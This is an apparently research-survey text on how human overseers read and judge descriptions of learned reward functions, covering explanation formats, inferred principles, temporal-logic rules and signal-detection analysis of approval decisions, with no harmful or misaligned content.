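The overseer asks the car to explain its reward for a situation in which a person is walking a dog. The car gives the reward and a number for how much each feature influenced it. If the number for "dog" is close to zero, the overseer has found the problem before the car encounters a dog without a person. The overseer rejects the explanation, the car gives explanations from other possible reward functions, and the overseer picks the one closest to what they want. The learning algorithm then updates the reward function, and the process repeats.

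In computer experiments on five tasks, adding more demonstrations eventually stopped helping because the new ones kept showing the same situations. Feedback on explanations did help, and when the explanations showed the direction of each feature's influence, agents trained on the corrected reward did as well as possible in four of the five tasks.

Explanations that showed the size of each influence but not its direction could make agents perform worse than no explanations. In the dog task, agents earned an average reward of −6.1 without explanations and −13.5 with these explanations. The best possible average was −2.6. The explanations indicated that dogs mattered, but the algorithm couldn't determine from them whether the car should gain or lose points for stopping.

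The experiments used a simulated overseer instead of human participants. It could always tell which of two explanations was closer to the intended reward, which real people may not manage. For a linear reward function, the explanation is the same list of weights whichever situation the overseer asks about, so people would probably misread it in the ways they misread other lists of weights. The choice of situation makes a difference when a feature's influence depends on what else is present, but the overseer still has to think of asking about the relevant situation, such as one involving dogs.

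### Showing behavior or naming the uncertain feature

A robot can do that task for the overseer by working out which feature its demonstrations have left unclear. The program by Merker and colleagues measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation that simulated demonstrators produce when they pursue or ignore that feature. If people always keep the mug upright but pass the laptop at very different distances, the program infers that they probably weren't paying attention to the laptop. The robot then asks about the unclear feature by name.

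In simulations, asking about the features the program had identified generally improved the learned reward faster than asking about random ones. The study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested whether people would respond to the question in a useful way. In one task the robot needed to learn about distance from a person, and in the other about distance from a laptop. Each participant gave three demonstrations per task in each of these conditions:

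| Condition | What happened before the demonstrations | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | The robot asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| Rollout | The robot carried the mug as it had learned to, then asked | −0.016 |
| Explanation | The robot said it was uncertain about the feature, and asked the person to focus on it | +0.021 |

The change measures how the new demonstrations affected the robot's learned reward, judged by how well the trajectories it favored met the true objectives. The explanation did statistically significantly better than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the full scale.

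Watching the rollout helped people surprisingly little. Afterwards, they often reported focusing on the wrong feature, perhaps because a single trip past a laptop doesn't show why the robot took that path.

#### How much of the gain came from the explanation

After an explanation, the algorithm assumed that the person had concentrated on the named feature, so it used the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and the original ones for the rest. In the other conditions, it gave all the features equal weight because it had no information about which ones the person was attending to.

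When the researchers removed the special weighting, the result for the explanation fell from +0.021 to −0.017, almost the same as for the other conditions. When they applied it to every condition, the explanation still had the best result, but the differences were no longer significant. So the demonstrations themselves were not clearly better for learning, and much of the benefit came from giving the algorithm information about what the robot had asked.

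That is an advantage for a system that learns from people, because a robot can use this information only if it has asked a specific question. It is much weaker evidence that people understand a reward function better from a sentence than from a recording.

The two conditions also differed in more than format. People who received the explanation were given the answer and told what to focus on, while people in the rollout condition had to work out the answer themselves. To isolate the effect of format, a study could compare the explanation with a recording that highlights the laptop, or with two recordings of movements that pass it at different distances.

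Two other aspects of the study made the explanation more likely to help. It always named the right feature, whereas a real program will sometimes name the wrong one and draw people's attention away from the actual problem. Participants also knew all four objectives in advance, so they didn't have to decide whether the laptop mattered, as an overseer might have to. The study had only 12 participants, who had moderate experience with robots, so it can't show how often these difficulties would arise in practice.

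Five participants preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance. Those who chose the explanation liked knowing what to concentrate on, while those who chose the rollout found it easier to correct a movement they had seen. One of them described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". A robot could offer both by performing its trip and then naming the feature it is unsure about.

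Combining them might also make the sentence less ambiguous. Some people took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and brought the mug closer to it than they had in the other conditions. Others thought they should keep the mug as far away as possible. As a result, the distances varied more after the explanation than in the other conditions, and the demonstrations pulled the learned reward in opposite directions. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the intended behavior along with the name of the feature.

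## Descriptions in plain language and in formal logic

The robot in the mug experiment described one feature in one sentence when it named the laptop. A few sentences can describe a whole objective, such as "The robot hurries, avoids rugs if the detour is short, and will pass a laptop to save time". Anyone can read this without knowing what a weight is. Text is especially useful for reward models, which have no list of features to print. But ordinary words leave many details unspecified, including how long a detour can be and still count as short. Formal logic removes much of that vagueness, but few people can read its notation.

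### Turning choices into written principles

One way to compress the choices behind a reward model into a short list of principles comes from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a language model uses them to judge responses. The inverse method starts with the judgments and works back to the principles:

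1. A language model looks at each pair of responses and the choice someone made. It proposes reasons for the choice, in the form of instructions such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar proposals.
3. The program keeps one proposal, picked at random, from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair, it answers that the principle favors the first response, favors the second or doesn't apply.
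5. The program compares these answers with the original choices. It discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones.

The ranking favors broad principles. A principle that applies to 60 of 100 pairs and gets 40 of them right scores 40 − 20 = 20. One that applies to 20 pairs and gets 19 right scores 19 − 1 = 18, although it is far more reliable when it applies. A reader who assumes the top-ranked principle reflects the strongest preference could therefore be wrong.

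To test a finished list, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and counted how often the model reproduced the original choices. In the hardest test, they reversed people's choices, so that the response people had rejected counted as the better one. Without any principles, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With principles drawn from 65 pairs, it matched 66% on new pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, did no better than chance with the same principles. How well a list describes preferences depends partly on who reads it, so a designer can't infer from one language model's good score how well people would do.

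Different lists can also reproduce the same choices equally well. Some of the lists for the original, unreversed choices included a principle to prefer verbose or redundant responses, which the annotators probably didn't follow on purpose. An overseer who sees only one list can't tell that others would fit equally well. A designer could run the method several times and mark the principles that recur.

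### Naming features that a program has found

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) represent each response in a pair as a list of 1,536 numbers that capture its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then looks at five pairs with very high values of a feature and writes a short label for how the responses differ, such as "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a response, after accounting for the response's length.

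Across seven datasets, a regression on the features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A full reward model reached 0.77. But the regression used the features' numerical values, not their labels, so its success doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

The researchers tested the words separately by having a language model read 300 pairs for each label and judge which response fitted the label better. They kept the label if these judgments had a statistically significant correlation with the feature's values. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a label can pass even if it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. The average correlation was 0.33. Three machine-learning researchers also rated 47 features that predicted choices, and found all 47 clear and 41 helpful.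 A clear label can still be wrong, and these raters did not have to predict anything from the labels.

Movva and colleagues compared their features with principles from inverse constitutional AI on five datasets. Of 50 candidates from each method, 43 features and 28 principles significantly predicted people's choices. The principles omitted that users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, often preferred unsafe responses. An overseer could therefore think a list of sensible principles is complete when it lacks the preference they most need to know about.

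### Letting people correct the sentences

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested people as well as models. In one experiment, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 chose between films. The program described their preferences with ten named dimensions in each experiment, such as "emotional depth" for films. These dimensions predicted choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

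After each of 20 choices, some participants also saw three statements that the program had inferred about their preferences. One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could change its wording, on a scale that ran from "prefer to skip" through "indifferent" to "love". The table shows how much these edits improved predictions of the participants' other choices, in percentage points:

| What people could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
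|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove a statement | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the wording | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In the one case where edits didn't improve predictions, people still clearly preferred the summary with the edits and rated its predictions as more accurate. People can evidently recognize themselves in a description even when it predicts their choices no better than the alternative.

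The three methods leave a gap in the evidence about readers:

| Method | What predicted the choices | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse constitutional AI | A language model that read the principles | Supplied the original choices |
| What's in My Human Feedback? | A regression on the features' values | Supplied the choices and rated the labels |
| Weights to words | A statistical model, with or without people's edits | Edited statements about themselves and rated the results |

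An overseer has to work out what a description of someone else's preferences, or a machine's, implies. Researchers could test how well people do this by giving them a list of principles that describe a reward model's preferences, then asking which response in each of several new pairs the model will score higher. A comparison group could see example choices instead of the principles.

Such a test would also need text that describes the reward model itself. Inverse constitutional AI and *What's in My Human Feedback?* describe people's choices, and two reward models trained on the same choices can differ, as the ones that favored "Love" and "Freedom" did. A designer could come closer to describing the reward model by having it choose between the responses in each pair and then extracting principles from its choices.

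### What a label covers

Like the name of a group of features, a fluent principle can hide the cases behind it. Readers may take a label to cover more than the preference it names, or less. Three labels from Movva and colleagues show how this can happen:

| What the response does | Effect on how often people chose it | What a reader might conclude | What the researchers found or warned about |
|---|---|---|---|
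| Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points | The annotators dislike environmentalism | The topic was irrelevant to the prompts |
| Refuses the user's request | −31 points | Users dislike unhelpful refusals | Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | People dislike evasive answers | A model may learn to avoid all uncertainty |

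In the sustainability example, readers would take the label too broadly. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left, and the example conversations suggest that they just didn't want eco-friendly advice when they had asked about something else. The program computes its features from the responses without the prompts, so a label can easily omit when the preference applies.

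However, training can make the broad reading accurate. A reward model trained on these choices may penalize mentions of sustainability even when someone asks about it, in which case the overseer would be wrong about the annotators but right about the reward model. In the uncertainty example, a reader who thinks only of evasive answers would read the label too narrowly and might approve a reward model that penalizes honest expressions of uncertainty.

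Labels such as "people prefer lists" also hide disagreement between people. In the same dataset as the sustainability example, annotators strongly favored lists over paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

The simplest fix is to report how often a label applies and how often it is right when it does. Findeis and colleagues measured both for a principle favoring responses that are "overly lengthy" and lack brevity. In one dataset from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), the principle applied to 97% of pairs but matched people's choices in only 57% of those. Someone who read only "people prefer long answers" would probably expect a much higher figure. Readers could also see a label's limits from an example that fits it and a similar one that doesn't.

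### How strong is "strongly prefers"?

A writer could reasonably say "people strongly prefer the honest answer" whether the reward model predicts that people will choose that answer in 73, 88 or 95 of 100 comparisons. "Strongly" also leaves unclear whether nearly everyone prefers the honest answer, perhaps only slightly, or whether those who prefer it care a great deal. The reward model's probability measures only how often people choose a response.

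Health researchers have studied similar words for risks. The European Commission recommends that medicine leaflets use "common" for side effects that affect between 1 and 10 people in 100, and "very common" for anything above that. Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, showed such terms to 141 Dutch people who had or had survived cancer. About half saw only the words, and the rest also saw a number, as in "common, 10 out of 100". Participants then estimated their own chance of having each side effect:

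| Term | Intended risk | Average estimate from words alone | Average estimate from words and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10% | 67.5% | 33.6% |
| Very common | 40% | 74.9% | 53.7% |

Adding "very" raised the estimate by only about 7 points, although the intended risk rose by 30. Including the numbers widened the difference between estimates to 20 points. If words for preferences work the same way, readers will barely distinguish "prefers" from "strongly prefers" unless a number follows.

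Even with the numbers, people's estimates were inaccurate. Those who had just read "10 out of 100" put their own risk at 34% on average. Some may have had good reasons for a higher estimate, since the question was about their personal risk and more than half had been through chemotherapy. They might have given lower answers if asked about 100 other people.

The words also had more effect when they seemed personal. When a description referred to people of the participant's own sex and age with the same cancer, estimates from words alone rose by another 5 to 8 points, but estimates from words and numbers didn't change significantly. An overseer who reads "users like you strongly prefer this" may therefore overestimate the preference more than one who reads about users in general.

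This evidence is indirect, and unlike a side effect, a preference has a natural starting point of 50%, where people are equally likely to choose either response. The experiment can't predict whether readers will overestimate "strongly prefers", but it does support writing "People would choose the honest answer in 88 of 100 comparisons, a strong preference" instead of leaving readers to supply the number. The same applies to "like" and "love" in the film experiment, where each word stood for a range of numbers in the program, but participants may have had other amounts in mind when they picked one.

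### Gist and verbatim detail

Numbers alone have the opposite weakness, since a reader can know an exact figure without knowing what to make of it. Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people understand and remember information, explains this by proposing that people store the same information in several forms at once. The most exact form is the verbatim one, such as "52.37% of the posts came from the most active 10% of accounts". The gist is the meaning a person takes from it, such as "suspiciously high". People tend to decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes between their options.

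For the coffee robot, the verbatim information is "step −1, rug −2, laptop −6". One gist is "it will pass a laptop to save time". Many readers would instead reach the gist "it avoids laptops", which is wrong for the owner's flat. A designer can prevent that mistake by writing the gist for them, but if the designer's gist is wrong, readers may believe it because they may never check it against the numbers.

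Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, tested whether explaining the gist of an automated tool's output helps people use the tool. They recruited 205 participants online to judge whether an article was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign, using a program that reports how links spread on social media. Everyone read how the program calculates its numbers. A randomly chosen group also read what the numbers mean. They learned, for instance, that a link spreading on many platforms might indicate a campaign, and that most links score 1 or lower on this measure.

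Each person judged one of three articles, on a scale from −3 (certainly not part of a campaign) to +3 (certainly part of one). The average ratings, calculated from the published regression, were:

| Signs of coordination | Numbers only | Numbers and gist |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Some | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Clear | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The gist doubled the gap between articles with no signs and articles with clear signs, from about 1 point to 2. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the changes for individual articles were not. People in both groups barely distinguished some signs from clear signs. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, because gists tend to sort things into rough categories such as "none" and "some".

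The experiment's design favored the gist. The group that received it had more to read and learned facts about how to use the numbers, in addition to seeing them worded differently. The researchers also classified the articles by the same numbers that the explanation taught people to interpret. Each category had only one article, so the articles' topics may also have affected the results.

If the result applies here, a gist should help an overseer decide whether the robot ever takes coffee past the laptop. It would be much less useful for choosing between a robot that does so on 2% of trips and one that does so on 10%. A display could put the gist first and the figures directly below.

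### Reading a rule in signal temporal logic

Designers can make a description more exact by writing it in formal logic. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how measurements, such as a robot's distance from a laptop, must behave over time. Its operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment in an interval, and F ("finally") means that it holds at some moment. A rule for the coffee robot could be:

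F[0,20](d_desk < 1) ∧ G[0,8](d_laptop > 1)

The distances d are in meters, the numbers in square brackets are steps, and ∧ means "and". In English, the robot must come within 1 meter of the desk at some point in the first 20 steps, and it must stay more than 1 meter from the laptop for the first 8 steps.

The robot could satisfy this rule by waiting in the kitchen for 8 steps, carrying the coffee past the laptop and arriving at step 12. The rule is therefore wrong for an owner who never wants coffee near the laptop, even though it looks careful and its English translation is correct. One good trip can't show that a rule is safe, because the rule is unsafe if it allows even one bad trip.

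Rules that programs learn from data can be harder to read. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote this one as a simple case:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)

φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31), φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

Here ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and z, y and v_y are measurements. There are two ways to satisfy the rule. In one, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the other, z reaches 1.69 at least once between 470 and 491, and y drops below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. A single moment with z at or above 1.69 is enough to satisfy ¬φ₁, but readers could easily take it to mean that z is never below 1.69.

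### Can people tell whether a rule is safe?

Researchers often describe rules written in formal logic as interpretable. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a rule that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the rule. Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers wrote the rules, so the results are direct evidence about specifications, but not about objectives learned from people.

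Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People tended to call rules valid. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An overseer who called a rule valid when it allowed a loss would be making a false acceptance.

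Each participant saw rules in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation and a decision tree. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, although people tended to prefer the English. The unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the only problem. Someone who understands every word of "stay more than 1 meter from the laptop for 8 steps" still has to think of waiting in the kitchen. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder, but even the longest had only 49 symbols. People more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28).

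### Practice with examples

If people fail because they don't explore enough plans, making them draw some might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in a follow-up also titled *STL*. They asked 55 people to judge ten rules each in a similar game, where an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting close to an opponent. One group only read the rules. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the rule before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked whether each route satisfied the rule.

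| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, even though drawing routes took nearly twice as long. With fewer than 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The scores also leave out eight people who gave up, half of them from the group that only read the rules.

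All three groups did better than chance, which was 50% because there were only two answers. The scores aren't comparable with the earlier 45% because the game, rules and number of answers differed. This time, people were not significantly better at judging valid rules than invalid ones, so the bias toward "valid" may depend on how researchers set up the task.

Without checks, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. But when a rule was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rule well enough to find winning routes, but didn't find a losing one. One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rule would prevent it. Hurley and colleagues suggest studying whether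 people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, would do better.

### Misconceptions about temporal logic

Some mistakes come from the logic itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) tested learners and researchers on linear temporal logic (LTL), a close relative of STL that uses true-or-false conditions and no numerical time limits. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and one set of tasks that participants solved while thinking aloud. Both groups made similar errors, most often when translating English into logic.

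According to Siu and colleagues' summary, people misunderstood F and U ("until"). They also left out F or G where it was needed, or acted as if one were there when it wasn't. Small slips of this kind can change a rule completely, as these examples for the coffee robot show:

| Formula | What someone might intend | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| ¬laptop | The robot never goes near the laptop | The robot isn't near the laptop at the start |
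| G(¬laptop) | The same | The robot never goes near the laptop |
| G(desk) | The robot gets to the desk | The robot is at the desk the whole time |
| kitchen U ready | The robot stays in the kitchen until the coffee is ready, if it ever is | The same, but the coffee must be ready at some point |

Participants generally did well at translating logic into English. An overseer who only reads a rule may therefore make fewer mistakes of this kind than one who tries to correct it. But a good translation wasn't enough in the capture-the-flag study, where people had to work out everything the rule allowed.

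Familiar words inside a formula can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies of computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language, who tended to fall back on everyday reasoning when formulas referred to things in the real world. In G(¬laptop), G and ¬ have exact logical meanings, but "laptop" is only a label. If the robot's camera recognizes only open laptops, a reader of the formula will expect more protection than the rule provides.

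### Letting machines check the rules

A defender of formal methods could reply that people don't need to read the rules, because software can apply them. A program can check exactly whether a given trip satisfies an STL rule, as it did for the participants who received checks on their routes. With a good enough model of the robot and the flat, software can sometimes prove that every possible trip satisfies the rule, which engineers call verification. Someone still has to decide whether the rule expresses what people want (validation), but that person could judge examples derived from the rule instead of reading the formula.

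Hurley and colleagues suggest a way to choose the examples. STL can measure the margin by which a trip satisfies a rule. If the coffee robot comes within 1.1 meters of the laptop during the first 8 steps, the trip satisfies that part of the rule by 0.1 meters. A program could look for a varied set of trips that barely satisfy the rule and show them to the overseer.

The variety matters as much as the narrow margins. When the robot waits in the kitchen and then passes the laptop, it easily satisfies both parts of the rule, because it can be far from the laptop during the first 8 steps and it reaches the desk well before step 20. A search limited to near misses could skip this trip, but a search for different kinds of trips should find it. The owner could then reject the rule without knowing what G means.

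Hurley and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it. It would spare people the task they did worst, thinking of the permitted failure themselves. It would also give formal rules an advantage over written principles, which have no exact meaning for a program to check. Given the same list of principles, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo reached very different judgments.

Checking a rule by machine helps predict a system's behavior only to the extent that the system follows the rule. If a program has inferred the rule from a robot's past behavior, the robot may break it in a new situation. Neither a proof about the rule nor the examples the overseer approved would then apply to that situation.

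## How format affects confidence and the decision to approve

Whatever the format, the overseer eventually has to approve or reject the objective. Most experiments so far have measured what people understood or which display they liked, not this decision. A display that people like and feel sure about may not lead to better decisions, because it can make every objective look more acceptable, including the bad ones.

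### Hits, false acceptances and bias

Signal detection theory separates two things that a single accuracy figure mixes together: how well people tell two kinds of case apart, and how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. An overseer's decision about an objective has four possible outcomes:

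| | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good objective | Hit | False rejection |
| Bad objective | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The theory assumes that each objective gives the overseer an impression of how acceptable it is. Good objectives make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer approves whenever the impression is above some threshold. If H is the share of good objectives that people approve and F is the share of bad ones, the formulas that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use are

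d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the center, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.9) is about 1.28. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad objectives make. It is 0 when people can't tell good objectives from bad ones. The response bias c gives the position of the threshold. It is negative when people lean toward approving and positive when they lean toward rejecting.

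Suppose people use one of two displays to judge the objectives of many household robots:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Good objectives approved | 90% | 70% |
| Bad objectives approved | 70% | 30% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Response bias c | −0.90 | 0 |
| Correct decisions if half the objectives are good | 60% | 70% |
| Correct decisions if 95% are good | 87% | 70% |

People tell good objectives from bad ones better with display B. But if 950 of 1,000 objectives are good, people using A correctly approve 855 and correctly reject 15, for a total of 870 right. People using B correctly approve 665 and correctly reject 35, for a total of 700. A's users are therefore more accurate overall, although they approve 35 of the 50 bad objectives and B's users approve only 15. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 95% of the time, which is more often than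 either group.

Users of B catch 20 more bad objectives but wrongly reject 190 more good ones. At these thresholds, B is worth using only if a false acceptance does at least 9.5 times as much harm as a false rejection, which could easily be true of a robot that might injure someone.

Thresholds can also change. If B's users became more lenient and approved 90% of the good objectives, they would approve about 59% of the bad ones, given their d′ of 1.05. That is still fewer than A's 70%. The best threshold depends on the situation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are equally accurate, and that leaning toward acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate.

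Low sensitivity can have two causes, which need different fixes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether signs of a problem are available to overseers and whether overseers notice them. The average for "fragile things" didn't show the sleeping cat's low weight. A list of 40 features would show it, but people might miss it.

### Displays that move the threshold

In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. This recommendation came alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

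Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations than in the group without help, so people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c, which is a reason to doubt that expert overseers would avoid the shift.

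Extra detail can also push the threshold the other way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used five language models as overseers and analyzed 4,551 of their judgments about restaurant recommendations. Each bad recommendation broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the evidence was always visible. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work.

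As accounts of careful checking grew more detailed, the models acting as overseers rejected more correct recommendations, though together they still caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. The most susceptible model's false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while those of two Claude models barely changed. An accuracy score alone would not have shown that the increase was in false rejections rather than missed errors. People may react differently from these models.

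The tendency to call formal rules valid in the capture-the-flag study was also a bias toward approval.

### The format people like and the format that helps

The clearest conflict appears in Tambwekar and Gombolay's *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (2024). They gave 231 people the rules by which a simulated self-driving car chose its actions on a three-lane highway. Each person saw the rules in one of four formats: a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions), a paragraph of text, a simplified version of that text with a clearer layout, or a program of if-else statements. Participants watched short clips and predicted the car's next actions in four situations, first without the rules and then with them.

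People with the tree made significantly more correct predictions than people with either text. Yet people who read the simplified text rated it more useful than others rated the tree or the program. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also scored answers by weighting each one by the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. They added the weight for a right answer, subtracted it for a wrong one, and compared the totals with and without the rules. Someone who gave the same right answer both times but went from "not confident" to "extremely confident" would gain 0.8 points without having learned anything about the car's next move. The tree's advantage also appeared in the plain count of right answers, so it doesn't depend on this score.

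The best format also depended on the reader. People with little experience of computer science did relatively better with the simplified text, and one participant with no such background called the program "functionally useless". People who first watched a video of the car crashing had a less favorable attitude toward it than people who saw it reach the finish line, but they applied the rules equally well.

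This experiment tested a policy from a collection that people had specified, so it is not direct evidence about learned rewards. A tree suits a policy because the reader can follow its branches from a situation to an action. A reader who saw the coffee robot's three weights drawn as a tree would still have to work out the routes.

#### Seven kinds of explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared more formats in a study of 286 people. Participants answered common-sense questions about imaginary people, and a virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, and any explanation it gave on those questions supported the wrong answer.

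Participants then rated the explanations on a 30-item survey with a maximum score of 210. Counterfactual sentences, which described how the situation would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right, averaged 177, significantly higher than the 158 average in the group without explanations. A table of probabilities for each answer averaged 145, significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in trust, or in how often they accepted the agent's right or wrong suggestions. The study had about 36 people per group, so it could have missed moderate differences.

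People who rated the explanations highly tended to answer more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, compared with 0.56 between ratings and trust. A survey like this is therefore a much better guide to whether people trust a system than to whether they make good decisions with it.

#### When liking and performance agree

The format people prefer can also be the one that helps them. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, had 17 people direct a virtual car through a city with navigation advice that was faulty 30% of the time. Participants ranked explanations in sentences above saliency maps and decision trees, and they accepted faulty advice less often with sentences than with saliency maps. But faulty advice always mentioned something irrelevant, such as the time of day, which is probably easier to notice in a sentence.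 Several participants also did worst with the format they liked best.

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people again preferred sentences and performed better with them than with maps of important features. Decision trees were slower to use, but people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them. People who favored the maps did not do best with them, so letting overseers pick their own format does not guarantee better judgment.

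In a 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners chose between reward functions with and without an alignment score. They preferred having the score and chose better with it. Six of the 11 participants spent longer on the task without the score than with it, yet chose worse. However, the score gave them new information, while Tambwekar and Gombolay's formats all had the same content.

| Study | What people judged | Format they rated best | Format that helped most |
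|---|---|---|---|
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | A driving policy | Simplified text | Decision tree |
| Silva and colleagues | Answers to questions | Counterfactual sentences | No significant difference |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | Navigation advice | Sentences | Sentences, compared with saliency maps |
| Muslimani and colleagues | Reward functions | Score with a chart | Score, with or without the chart |

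Only the last of these studies tested rewards, and it had the fewest participants.

### Feeling informed

People readily say they understand more when they are given an explanation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people received an AI's recommendations for cooking an egg. Adding an explanation, in any of three formats, raised their ratings of how well they understood the system from 3.1 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that 128 people also felt they understood charts better, and trusted them more, when the charts came with an AI-written explanation. We can't tell from these ratings whether people learned something or only felt reassured.

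According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), most studies of whether correct explanations help people have focused on trust, and others have measured the joint accuracy of the person and the AI instead of what the person understood about the model.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured performance, using an AI that works with tables of data. People understood the AI better when an explanation gave a range of values that would change its output than when they had no explanation. Explanations that gave a single such value had no significant benefit, though many researchers assume they are effective. When people later had to imitate the AI's behavior, their performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation. An overseer who follows an explanation while it is on the screen may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

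### Visible weights and missed mistakes

The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are the closest large-scale parallel to showing people a reward function's weights. They used a linear model that predicted apartment prices in New York. Some participants saw that the model used two features and added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw eight features, or only the model's predictions.

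The researchers used the model's large weight for bathrooms to create a mistake. They showed people a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and the model added more than $1 million to its price for the bathrooms alone. In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, those who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't. The weights gave them the information they needed to find the fault, but seem to have distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

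In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer affected how well they corrected the mistake. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't, but the difference was no longer significant when the warning was shown. Designers of a reward display could try both remedies by asking overseers to choose a route before seeing the weights and by marking flats that differ from those in the demonstrations.

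In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

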